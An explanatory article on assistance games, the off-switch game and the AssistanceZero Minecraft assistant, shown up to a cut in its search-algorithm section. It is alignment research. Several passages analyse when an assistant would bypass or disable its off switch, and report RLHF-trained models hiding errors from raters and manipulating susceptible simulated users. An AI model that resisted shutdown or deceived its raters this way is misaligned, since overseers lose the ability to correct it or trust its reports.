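# Training neural agents to solve assistance games, and what it shows about deference to an off switch

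## What is an assistance game, and why would its player accept being switched off?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine helping a person. Its two players, a human and an assistant, receive the same reward, but only the human knows the goal that determines it. The assistant has to work out the goal from what the human does while already trying to be useful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea its best-known form, and its abbreviation, CIRL, is still used as a name for the simplest games of this kind. A result that followed within months drew interest from people who worry about the control of advanced AI. It showed that, under certain assumptions, an assistant in this position can expect more reward if it lets the human switch it off than if it disables the switch.

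Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained the basic idea with an example in an interview with Filan (2021). A household robot watches a person get up, wash and go for a coffee. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that recovers a reward function from observed behaviour, would let the robot work out what the person wants. But a robot that adopted the recovered reward as its own would wash its own face and try to drink the coffee. The person would like to find coffee ready the next day when they come out of the bathroom. A robot that manages this has one fixed aim, which is that the person's morning goes well, and it learns the details by watching.

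The older technique also assumes that people behave as if nobody were watching. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them will probably act differently, for example by showing it where the spare coffee is or warning it about the hot plate. An assistance game allows for this because the human is a player who can take the assistant into account.

### The rules of the game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) define the version that matters most for neural agents in *AssistanceZero*, where they trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft. Their game has a set S of environment states, which both players see, separate sets of actions for the human and the assistant, and a set Θ of possible goals. At the start, the environment draws an initial state and a goal θ from a known probability distribution and reveals θ only to the human. At every step t, both players act, both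 receive the reward R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the two actions. The goal can be anything that defines success. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a programming task, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass.

A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions. The human's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), gives the probability of each human action in a given state under a given goal. The assistant's policy, πᴿ(aᴿ | h), depends on the history h of states and actions so far, and θ appears nowhere in it. A single quantity, the joint expected return, measures how well the pair does:

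J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The sum runs over the steps of the game. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over goals, starting states and any randomness during play.

A shared reward often gives the human a reason to teach the robot, although the definition doesn't mention teaching. In a toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ, a staple is worth 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ. She goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only her own turn and makes two paperclips, the robot concludes that she favours them and makes 90 more, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she is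 nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Her action both earns reward and signals her preferences, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) places the tension between these two uses at the core of the problem.

### How the assistant reads the human

The assistant represents what it has learned about θ as a belief b, a probability for each possible goal. When the human acts, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

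b′(θ) = b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) / Σ b(θ′) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ′), summing over all goals θ′

The assistant raises the probability it assigns to a goal when a person with that goal would have been comparatively likely to do what the human just did. To estimate that likelihood and interpret every action, the assistant needs a human model, which is an assumed or learned rule for how a person with a given goal acts.

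*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and one block already stands on top of another. Under goal A, the only good next move is to place a block at the side. Goal B needs a block at the side and one more on top, in either order. The robot models the human as choosing at random among the best moves for her goal, as if she were building alone. Suppose she places a block at the side. She would certainly do this under goal A and would do it half the time under goal B, so a robot that began at even odds now gives A a probability of 2/3. In general, a prior probability b for goal A becomes 2b/(1 + b).

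Under that formula, a robot that starts at 1/4 for goal A moves only to 0.4 after the human places her block on the side. It still favours B, and finishes B by adding a block on top. Had she put her block on top instead, the robot would have finished B by adding the side block. From any prior below one third, a human who wants A has no move that gets her A. Although the robot shares her reward and applies Bayes' rule correctly, she fails because its model of her omits the possibility that she placed the block to tell it something. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace this with a model of a person who anticipates how the robot will interpret her, and they prove that in a certain class of games one move is then enough to show the robot the goal, whatever it believed before. This example involves ordinary correction rather than an off switch, but even here the human's power to correct the robot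 depends on what it assumes about her.

If the designer fixes a human model, the assistant is the only player left with decisions to make, and the human becomes part of its environment. At each step the environment draws an action from πᴴ(· | s, θ), and the assistant sees that action and the new state but never the goal θ. This makes the game a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of one agent acting when part of the situation is hidden from it. Laidlaw and colleagues call it an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to earlier work by Shah and colleagues. Its solution is a best response, the assistant policy with the highest expected return against that human model. The belief b summarises everything in the history that bears on the goal, at least when the human model, like the one above, depends only on the current state and θ.

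Reducing the game to a POMDP with a fixed human model makes it possible to train the assistant with standard tools. However, a fixed model cannot change its behaviour in response to a better assistant, so any teaching has to be in the model from the start. In the original CIRL analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left both players' policies open. They reduced the search for the best pair of policies to a different POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players, and proved that some optimal pair depends only on the current state s and the robot's belief, except that the human's instructions also depend on θ, which only she sees. The human in that solution takes the robot's current belief into account, whereas a human policy that depends only on s and θ, as in the Minecraft game's formal definition, does not.

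### Ratings and shared rewards

Developers commonly train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward function to those choices, usually assuming that the more one output's true value exceeds the other's, the more likely people are to prefer it. They then train the model to score well on the fitted function. Unlike the human in an assistance game, the people giving feedback don't take part in the task.

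A rating can be wrong, most obviously when the rater sees only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that tries to install software for a user and fails. In one run the error message appears on the screen, and in another the assistant redirects it to where the user will never see it. The user takes a clean log as a good sign and prefers the second run, so training favours hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, standard RLHF selects for how good the work looks to the rater. If the resulting policy is worse than the best possible policy, the assistant overstates its success, spends effort on making an impression, or both.

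Experiments suggest the same. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up style feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, but that would not easily explain the selective targeting, since most of the simulated users were not susceptible.

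Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive the human. The assistant's reward depends on the true θ, so it gains nothing by convincing the human of a false success. They add that RLHF usually scores single responses, which discourages a model from asking a question now to do better in later turns, while a return summed over the whole interaction rewards such questions when they help. Their experiments did not include an RLHF-trained assistant, because they judged the method a poor fit for Minecraft, so the claim about deception rests on the structure of the objective. The claim also holds only to the extent that the reward used in training matches the hidden reward. This is easy to arrange in the Minecraft game, where the program holds the plan of the house and can count the correct blocks, but no comparable record exists of a real person's goals.

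Even an assistant that shares the human's reward exactly will not always keep the human fully informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither player sees everything, and proves that the best assistant must sometimes take an action that leaves the human with less information than an otherwise equivalent action would. One reason is that the choice of what to block can tell the human something the assistant has no other way to communicate. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. They describe RLHF as one algorithm for solving assistance games, and Lang and colleagues also treat it as a special case. On that view, RLHF and assistance games differ mainly in how much of the human's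 situation they model. RLHF treats the person's actions as statements of preference and, in its standard form, assumes that the person saw everything.

### Why waiting for the human pays

A machine that pursues a fixed objective has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether this changes when the machine works for a human whose preferences it does not fully know.

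In their game, the machine makes one decision and the human makes at most one. The machine has a possible action whose value to the human is U. Only the human knows U. The machine can act at once, for a payoff of U, switch itself off, for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets the action go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the machine off, for a payoff of 0. Both players receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game.

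Assume for now that the human never makes a mistake, so that she lets the action through exactly when U is at least 0. From the machine's point of view the three options have these expected values:

- acting at once: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than the average of U or 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Its advantage over acting is E[max(−U, 0)], the expected harm that the human would have stopped, and its advantage over switching off is E[max(U, 0)], the expected benefit that would have been lost. If the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both advantages are greater than zero and waiting is strictly best.

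Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the machine waits, the human approves the good cases and stops the bad ones, which raises the expected value to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The gain of 0.3 from waiting is the probability of harm times its size.

A more confident assistant still does best to ask first, but it gains less by asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, that might book Alice an expensive hotel. If Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking outright is worth 10 and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel, the values are 40 and 40.5. Rob still asks, but if being asked lowered Alice's utility by even one unit,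 Rob would do better to book without asking. An assistant that gets better at learning what people want will more often be this confident.

The derivation is an instance of an older result about the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a choice. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes the expected outcome worse for an agent who maximises expected utility. Here the machine needs to know only the sign of U, and it learns this from whether the human presses the switch.

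### What the argument needs

The machine has a reason to defer to the human only if it is uncertain about U. If it is certain, waiting for an error-free human gains nothing, because she will only do what the machine would have done anyway, and waiting for a human who sometimes makes mistakes is worse than deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the game is most valuable to the human when the spread of the machine's belief matches that of a correct Bayesian posterior. With more uncertainty than that, the machine is easier to stop but less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has many actions to choose from.

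Uncertainty alone would not make the machine accept being switched off either. An agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward function. Uncertainty matters here because the human's choice carries information about U. If the switch instead went off at random half of the time, waiting in the worked case would be worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, less than the 0.4 from acting at once, and a machine that maximises expected reward would bypass the switch. A human who sometimes errs falls somewhere between this random switch and an error-free judge.

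Her choice can also carry too little information because the machine knows things she does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that obtains code to delete a user's files. The user knows which of two operating systems she runs, and the assistant knows which one the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

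| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| User runs old system | +3 | −5 |
| User runs new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to refuse on the old system and accept on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The two average 7/4 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking, since the worst that can happen is a harmless failure, and waits only when it holds new-system code, which might crash the machine. No other pair of policies does as well. So an assistant that shares the user's interests exactly, and faces a user who reasons perfectly, still bypasses her half of the time. Garber and colleagues show that the guarantee returns when the human's observations already contain everything relevant that the assistant has observed. This seems to me the most troubling of the conditions for a capable system, which will often be useful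 because it sees more than its user does.

The machine must also lose nothing by waiting. In the off-switch game, an action has the same value whether or not the machine asks first, and Garber and colleagues note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this. The human's response is also the machine's only source of information about U, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A machine with another way to learn about U might disable the switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide alone.

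Good's theorem also requires the machine to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth observes that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will approximate it. He also observes that an agent which gives any probability to updating wrongly will face some decision in which it should turn down free information. This removes the guarantee but leaves open how often such decisions come up, and they may be rare for an assistant whose updates are nearly right.

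A neural network doesn't start with an explicit belief about the human's goal. Training adjusts its weights to raise rewards or improve predictions. If it produces probabilities over goals, as AssistanceZero does, those are also learned and may be badly overconfident. It trains mostly with models of humans, and its training environment may have no off switch. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that building the systems of that time as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce the existential risk from AI, because the available inference methods could not track the kind of uncertainty that truly advanced systems would require. Does a network trained on an assistance game assign accurate probabilities to the human's possible goals? Does it treat her reaching for the switch as evidence about her goal, even when waiting for her takes time it could have used to act?

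## Why were assistance games confined to toy problems until 2025?

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, these games had around ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting a particular fruit or gemstone on a grid. One reason is that the computation needed to plan under uncertainty about the goal grows very fast with the size of the game. The other is that the assistant needs a model of how people act, and an accurate one is hard to get. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had already identified both obstacles in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014).

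### How quickly the problem grows

With two possible goals, the assistant's belief is a single number, because the probability of goal A fixes the probability of goal B. With N goals, it is N − 1 numbers. If we allow only probabilities that are multiples of one tenth, there are 11 possible beliefs about two goals, 3,003 about six and about 20 million about twenty. An assistant policy has to give an action for each belief in every state of the environment.

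Writing the policy in terms of histories instead of beliefs doesn't help. If both players have five actions, there are 25 possible histories after one step and about 95 trillion after ten. Exact methods compare conditional plans, which fix a first action and then a reply to whatever the human does next. With three actions each, there are 3 plans for one step, 81 for two and 1,594,323 for three. Solvers discard most of these plans early, but there are still soon too many to compare.

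Data for the human model is also hard to get. Recordings of people working alone don't show how they would respond to help, and recordings of people being helped require an assistant that already works. If the model is wrong, the assistant will draw wrong conclusions, and more computing power will only make them more precise.

### Small games, solved by planning

Fern and colleagues studied assistance games in which the human follows a fixed policy. They proved that deciding whether any assistant policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when nothing in the environment is random. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists generally expect them to need exponential time in the worst case.

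The proof turns a logical formula into a game. Each possible goal is one clause of the formula, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and the assistant doesn't know which clause is the human's goal. The players take turns setting the variables, the human at random, and the assistant earns a point if the goal clause is true at the end. To guarantee the point, the assistant must make every clause true whatever the human does, and deciding whether it can is a known PSPACE-complete problem. But a human who moves at random reveals nothing about her goal. Fern and colleagues call these games "quite pathological" compared with those an assistant would meet in practice, where people move towards what they want.

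In an easier kind of assistance game, the assistant offers help with one particular action at each step. If the action suits the human's goal, she accepts and the assistant scores a point. Otherwise she ignores the offer and the assistant loses nothing. If the assistant always offers the action that suits the most probable set of remaining goals, each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability, so with G equally likely goals she refuses at most log₂ G times. That is at most 4 refusals for sixteen goals, 19 for a million, and 1,328 for 10⁴⁰⁰, which is roughly the number of possible houses in the Minecraft game. Minecraft doesn't meet the conditions, since the assistant loses a point for a wrong block, but the bound suggests that a huge number of goals is manageable when people act informatively and wrong guesses carry little penalty. However, no computer can list 10⁴⁰⁰ goals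 and check which ones remain.

Twelve graduate students tried assistants of this kind in computer games. In one game they crossed a 49-cell grid to fetch things like wood or gold. They had to open a door at every step unless the assistant had already opened the right one. Two versions of the assistant saved 55% and 51% of their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. With simulated users, searching three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but also raised the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

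The assistants ran this fast because they used simplified forms of a shortcut. It scores each action under every possible goal, as if that goal were known, then averages the scores, weighted by the probability the assistant assigns to each goal. This replaces one enormous problem with N ordinary ones. However, it treats all uncertainty about the goal as if it will disappear after the next step, so an action gets no credit for what it would reveal.

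That matters for the off-switch argument, because the whole benefit of waiting comes from what the assistant learns from the human's choice. In the earlier example, the action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise. The shortcut correctly values waiting for the human at 0.7. But it also assigns 0.7 to disabling the switch and pausing for a step, because it assumes that the assistant will know U by then. The true value of that option is 0.4. An assistant that plans this way would still pause before acting, but it would have no reason to leave the decision to the human.

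*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) deals with games in which the human adapts to the assistant. In the original CIRL analysis, a coordinator must give the human a list at each step that specifies an action for every possible goal. If she has |Aᴴ| actions and there are |Θ| goals, there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| such lists, and the coordinator must pair each list with each of the assistant's actions.

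Malik and colleagues noticed that most of these lists are unnecessary. A solver works backwards from the end of the game, so when it evaluates an assistant's plan, it already has the assistant's reply to each human action. Because the human knows her goal, the solver can calculate her best action directly and ignore the others. They proved that the resulting solution is still optimal. The method also let them replace the perfectly rational human with one who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on the values of her actions.

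They tested the method on a cooking game in which a human and a robot each add an ingredient or do nothing on every turn. Both earn 1 if they make the dish the human wants. With two ingredients, each player has three actions. The table shows how many joint choices the coordinator faces at each step and how long it took to find the best robot policy.

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's choices per step | Original method | Malik and colleagues' method |
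|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

In some solutions, the human used her actions to teach the robot what she wanted. Suppose a sandwich needs bread and meat, and soup needs bread, meat and tomatoes. A human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn. This wastes a move but lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup. With three ingredients, pairs that played the optimal solution always made the right dish, while a robot that assumed the human was acting as if alone failed up to half the time.

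A faster solver eased the first obstacle but not the second, because success still depended heavily on how the human behaved. In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time if the human taught, about 70% if she acted rationally but did not teach, and about 40% if she did neither. A very preliminary pilot study gave some encouraging signs that real people do teach.

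### Training a network instead

Neither Fern and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues trained a neural network. Instead of tracking an explicit belief, an agent can use a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step and can learn what to remember by trial and error in simulation.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who is still finding out what she likes. She chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs she doesn't know, and a robot tries to help her. The robot has to track her changing beliefs about her own tastes, so its own belief is a probability distribution over probability distributions. Chan recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that the solvers of the time scaled very poorly on such problems. In 2017 Chan instead trained a recurrent network with proximal policy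 optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to assist five simple simulated learners. On some of the test problems, Chan ran a conventional solver for hours and confirmed that the network had found the best policy.

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained networks for both players. The game took place on a 5 × 5 grid with ten objects of two kinds. The goal was to collect one kind, so there were only two possible goals. One network was given the goal and the other, the assistant, was not. Each game lasted ten steps. Both networks received +1 for every correct object and −1 for every wrong one, and neither had a channel for messages.

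The pair averaged 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for a network trained to play alone and 4.9 when the assistant could see the goal. An assistant without memory never collected anything. When Woodward and colleagues deducted 0.4 points for each move by the player that knew the goal, that player left most of the collecting to the assistant, which earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. The assistant had learned to infer the goal from its partner's movements, and sometimes from its partner staying still.

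The assistant also learned to look for information. When each player could see only the neighbouring cells, the assistant followed its partner until the partner's actions revealed the goal, then collected objects by itself. In another version, there was one object, and the assistant knew the goal in half of the games. When it did not know, it moved into its partner's view, and the partner then stepped towards the object only if the object was worth collecting. These moves work as a question and an answer, and the players learned them from the shared reward alone.

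Ten people then played with the trained assistants and scored 4.2 on average, compared with 3.8 alone. In 12% of games the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Excluding those games, the average was 4.7, statistically the same as when the assistant played with the network it had trained with. The assistants could coordinate with people but sometimes misread them, because they had learned the habits of one artificial partner. In one experiment, for example, the networks tended to set off in the same direction in every game, but that direction varied between training runs. Training also failed often. In the image-based version that people played, 64% of runs failed even with the more stable of two designs.

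Later work did more to strengthen the case for assistance games than to scale them up. Shah and colleagues (2020) compared assistance with reward learning, in which a system first learns what people want and then acts on it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that an assistant can satisfy human preferences better. An assistant that learns and acts at the same time can start with work that every goal requires and ask only when the answer would change what it does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) used inverse planning from instructions, which treats the human as a planner and looks for the goal that best explains what she says and does. Laidlaw and colleagues class this work as small-scale too. They add that human models based on planning or reinforcement learning, including the one Woodward and colleagues used, can differ significantly from real behaviour.

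Chan's retrospective adds a less technical explanation. By 2022 RLHF had become the usual method. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and that the theory was not very fruitful. If so, better algorithms alone would not have made the field popular.

### What is provably hard

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues asked how well any efficient algorithm could do. In their version of the game, each of T rounds has its own goal θₜ, the assistant moves after seeing the human's action, and the reward lies between 0 and 1. They measure success by assistance regret:

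Regret = α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πᴴₜ, πᴿₜ; θₜ)

The first sum is the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, and the second is the total reward the players received while learning. The factor α is the fraction of the best total they have to match, so at α = 1 they are compared with the full amount.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for both players with α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, and regret of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round goes to zero, so if the best pair would have averaged 0.9 per round, the learners are guaranteed to approach an average of at least 0.57. But the shortfall shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The bound also grows with the number of actions. With ten actions per player, it includes a factor of 100 and guarantees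 nothing for the first several hundred million rounds, although they note that this dependence may be loose. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the regret falls to order √T.

The guarantee holds when the human follows the prescribed algorithm and the assistant observes the reward after each round. Ordinary users would not follow such an algorithm. The guarantee also requires that the goals not be chosen in response to the players' moves. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that when an adversary chooses the goals this way, in some games no learning algorithm can avoid regret proportional to T.

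A small example shows why it is hard to do better than 1 − 1/e. Suppose a user has two buttons and six equally likely wishes, and the assistant has three possible responses. The first satisfies wishes 1, 2 and 3, the second satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and the third satisfies 2, 3, 4 and 5. The user and assistant need to agree on which response goes with each button. If they start with the response that satisfies the most wishes, they choose the third, and adding either of the others brings the total to five. The best choice is the first two responses, which together satisfy all six.

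With k buttons, this greedy method always covers at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of what the best choice covers. This fraction is three quarters for two buttons and falls towards 1 − 1/e as k grows. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e in general is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this result to assistance games. They show that unless RP = NP, no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a factor above 1 − 1/e with regret that grows slower than T. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems thought to have none.

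The hard part of the button game is choosing both policies together. Once the human's use of the buttons is fixed, the assistant can easily apply Bayes' rule to each button and pick the response with the highest expected reward. In Fern and colleagues' hard games, the human's policy is already fixed, and the difficulty comes from planning over many steps. Training an assistant against a fixed human model avoids having to choose both policies together, but the assistant must still plan over many steps.

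These worst-case results show that no efficient method succeeds on every game, but the games people care about may be much easier. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, for instance, identify a class that can be solved exactly in one step. A house also has far more structure than an arbitrary collection of wishes. Half of a wall is good evidence of what the other half will look like, and a network can learn such regularities from examples. It might reach 99% of the best possible reward on houses, or only 10%, without contradicting any theorem. The proofs don't guarantee that training will find a good policy, and standard reinforcement learning failed in Minecraft.

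The positive result does not cover the Minecraft game either. The algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of goals, which is too slow when there are 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant for a game of that size has to predict the goal piece by piece, without listing the possibilities. Only experiments can show how close its predictions and decisions come to those of the ideal assistant in the off-switch argument.

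## How does AssistanceZero learn to infer a hidden goal and act on it?

AssistanceZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains one neural network to predict the human's goal and next action, then plans with those predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues developed it after a standard algorithm failed in their test environment, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), where only the human can see the plan of the house.

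### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At every step a player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block, place one, or hand blocks to the other player. Placing a block means choosing a cell and a type, which gives 11,000 possible actions, and the other options bring the total to over 20,000. Most of these are impossible at any given moment because players have a limited reach and can't break air. Each player can see where the other one is and who last changed each cell.

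In the experiments both players had unlimited blocks. This makes the assistant's job harder, since it can't make itself useful by fetching materials.

The plans come from CraftAssist, a collection of Minecraft houses by people who could build whatever houses they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones to fit a space of 9 × 8 × 8 cells, and kept separate sets of houses for training and testing. They estimate that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the assistant can do some jobs while knowing very little about the plan. For example, it can dig out the foundation once the human has outlined it, but it needs specific information to add the final decorations.

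The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), which is the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state s into the goal θ. Both players receive the amount by which a step reduces this distance:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Here s′ is the state after the step. The paper prints the formula with the two terms the other way round, but the text beside it gives +1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one. Suppose the plan has planks in a cell that is now empty. Placing planks there reduces the distance from 1 to 0 and earns a point. Placing glass there raises the distance from 1 to 2, because someone must then break the glass and place the planks, so it loses a point. A remark in the paper's appendix puts the reward for a wrong block type at 0, but the edit distance implies −1, as does a data label in the published code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*.

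A game ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote their own simulator, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and makes millions of practice steps feasible. It can also connect to Minecraft itself, so people can play with the trained assistants.

### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

In their first experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used a fixed human model that imitated recorded players. They first tried to solve the resulting assistance POMDP with PPO, the algorithm Chan had used for much smaller problems. PPO lets the current policy play for a while, then makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less. PPO is model-free, meaning it learns only from the rewards that follow its actions and doesn't predict what the world will do next.

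PPO easily learns to build a house when it can see the plan, but the PPO assistant with a recurrent network contributed nothing when the plan was hidden.

An untrained assistant places blocks more or less at random, and nearly all of them are wrong. If a block is correct with probability p, placing it has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so placing it loses points on average when p is below 1/2, while doing nothing loses none. The clearest signal early in training is therefore against placing or breaking blocks, and the policy learns to build little or nothing. It then rarely makes the good guesses it would need to learn from.

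The reward is also very noisy. The players share it, so the assistant gains and loses points for human actions that it can influence only indirectly. A sensible guess can also be wrong for the particular house. PPO has to use this one number per step to learn both how to interpret the human's actions and how to build.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make the task easier by removing the network's memory, then rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and then adding a training signal that favoured the right block type. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks abandons the assistance game, and they warn that doing so could be dangerous. The table gives averages over 1,000 games with houses the assistants had not seen in training. Human actions are the blocks the human model placed or broke.

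| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and trained towards the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during tests | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

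With AssistanceZero, the human model did about a fifth less work and the pair finished more of the house. The best PPO assistant saved the human model nine actions out of 200.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report a larger set of 21 PPO variants. Only two built more than 1% of the house, and one scored −14.4%, meaning it did more damage than good. In some variants the network also had to predict the plan, much as AssistanceZero does. This didn't help, and adding it to the best variant reduced the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. Learning to predict the goal seems to be of little use unless the assistant uses the prediction to choose its actions.

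PPO can handle a hidden variable when it receives the variable's value, or an estimate of it, as an input. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a coach for people learning to fly racing drones in a simulator. The coach blends an expert pilot's commands with the learner's and decides how much to help. The hidden variable is the learner's skill, represented as a number between 0 and 1. During training, PPO received the simulated learner's true skill as an input, and with real people the coach used an estimate based on how they flew. In a study with 33 participants, this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

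This is not an assistance game, because the coach and the learner have different rewards. The method would also be hard to transfer to MBAG. An assistant that could see the plan throughout training would learn to build, but nothing in training would teach it caution. If it then received a guess instead of the plan, it would probably treat the guess as fact.

### Four predictions from one network

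AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many possible continuations and favours the moves that turn out best. This search requires knowing what position each move leads to and who has won at the end. In MBAG, the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a plan hidden from the assistant, so AssistanceZero predicts both.

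The network receives the current grid and carries a memory of earlier steps. Six convolutional blocks combine information from nearby cells, and two recurrent layers, of a type called LSTM, keep a memory for each cell. Four "heads", small output networks that share everything below them, then produce the predictions:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take.
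- The value head estimates the total discounted reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every cell, a probability for each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

AlphaZero already had the policy and value heads. The goal head takes the place of the theory's belief about the goal. It outputs 11,000 numbers, ten for each of the 1,100 cells, instead of a probability for every possible house.

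AssistanceZero's goal head learns from simulated games how the human's actions relate to the plan, without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its best possible output for each cell would be the exact probability given by Bayes' rule. That probability depends on how the human model behaves, so the trained network contains implicit assumptions about people.

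### One step of the search

Before each move, the search runs a number of simulations from the current history, 100 during training and 20 during tests. It builds a tree in which every node is a possible history and every branch is a pair of actions, one for each player. At each node it picks the assistant action a with the highest score:

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Q(h, a) is the average result of choosing a at history h in the simulations so far. The policy head supplies π(a | h). N(h, a) is the number of times the search has chosen a at h, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c is a constant, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1. The second term favours actions that have a high π(a | h) and that the search has rarely tried. Because there are many actions, the search first chooses a kind of action, such as placing a block, and then the cell and the block type.

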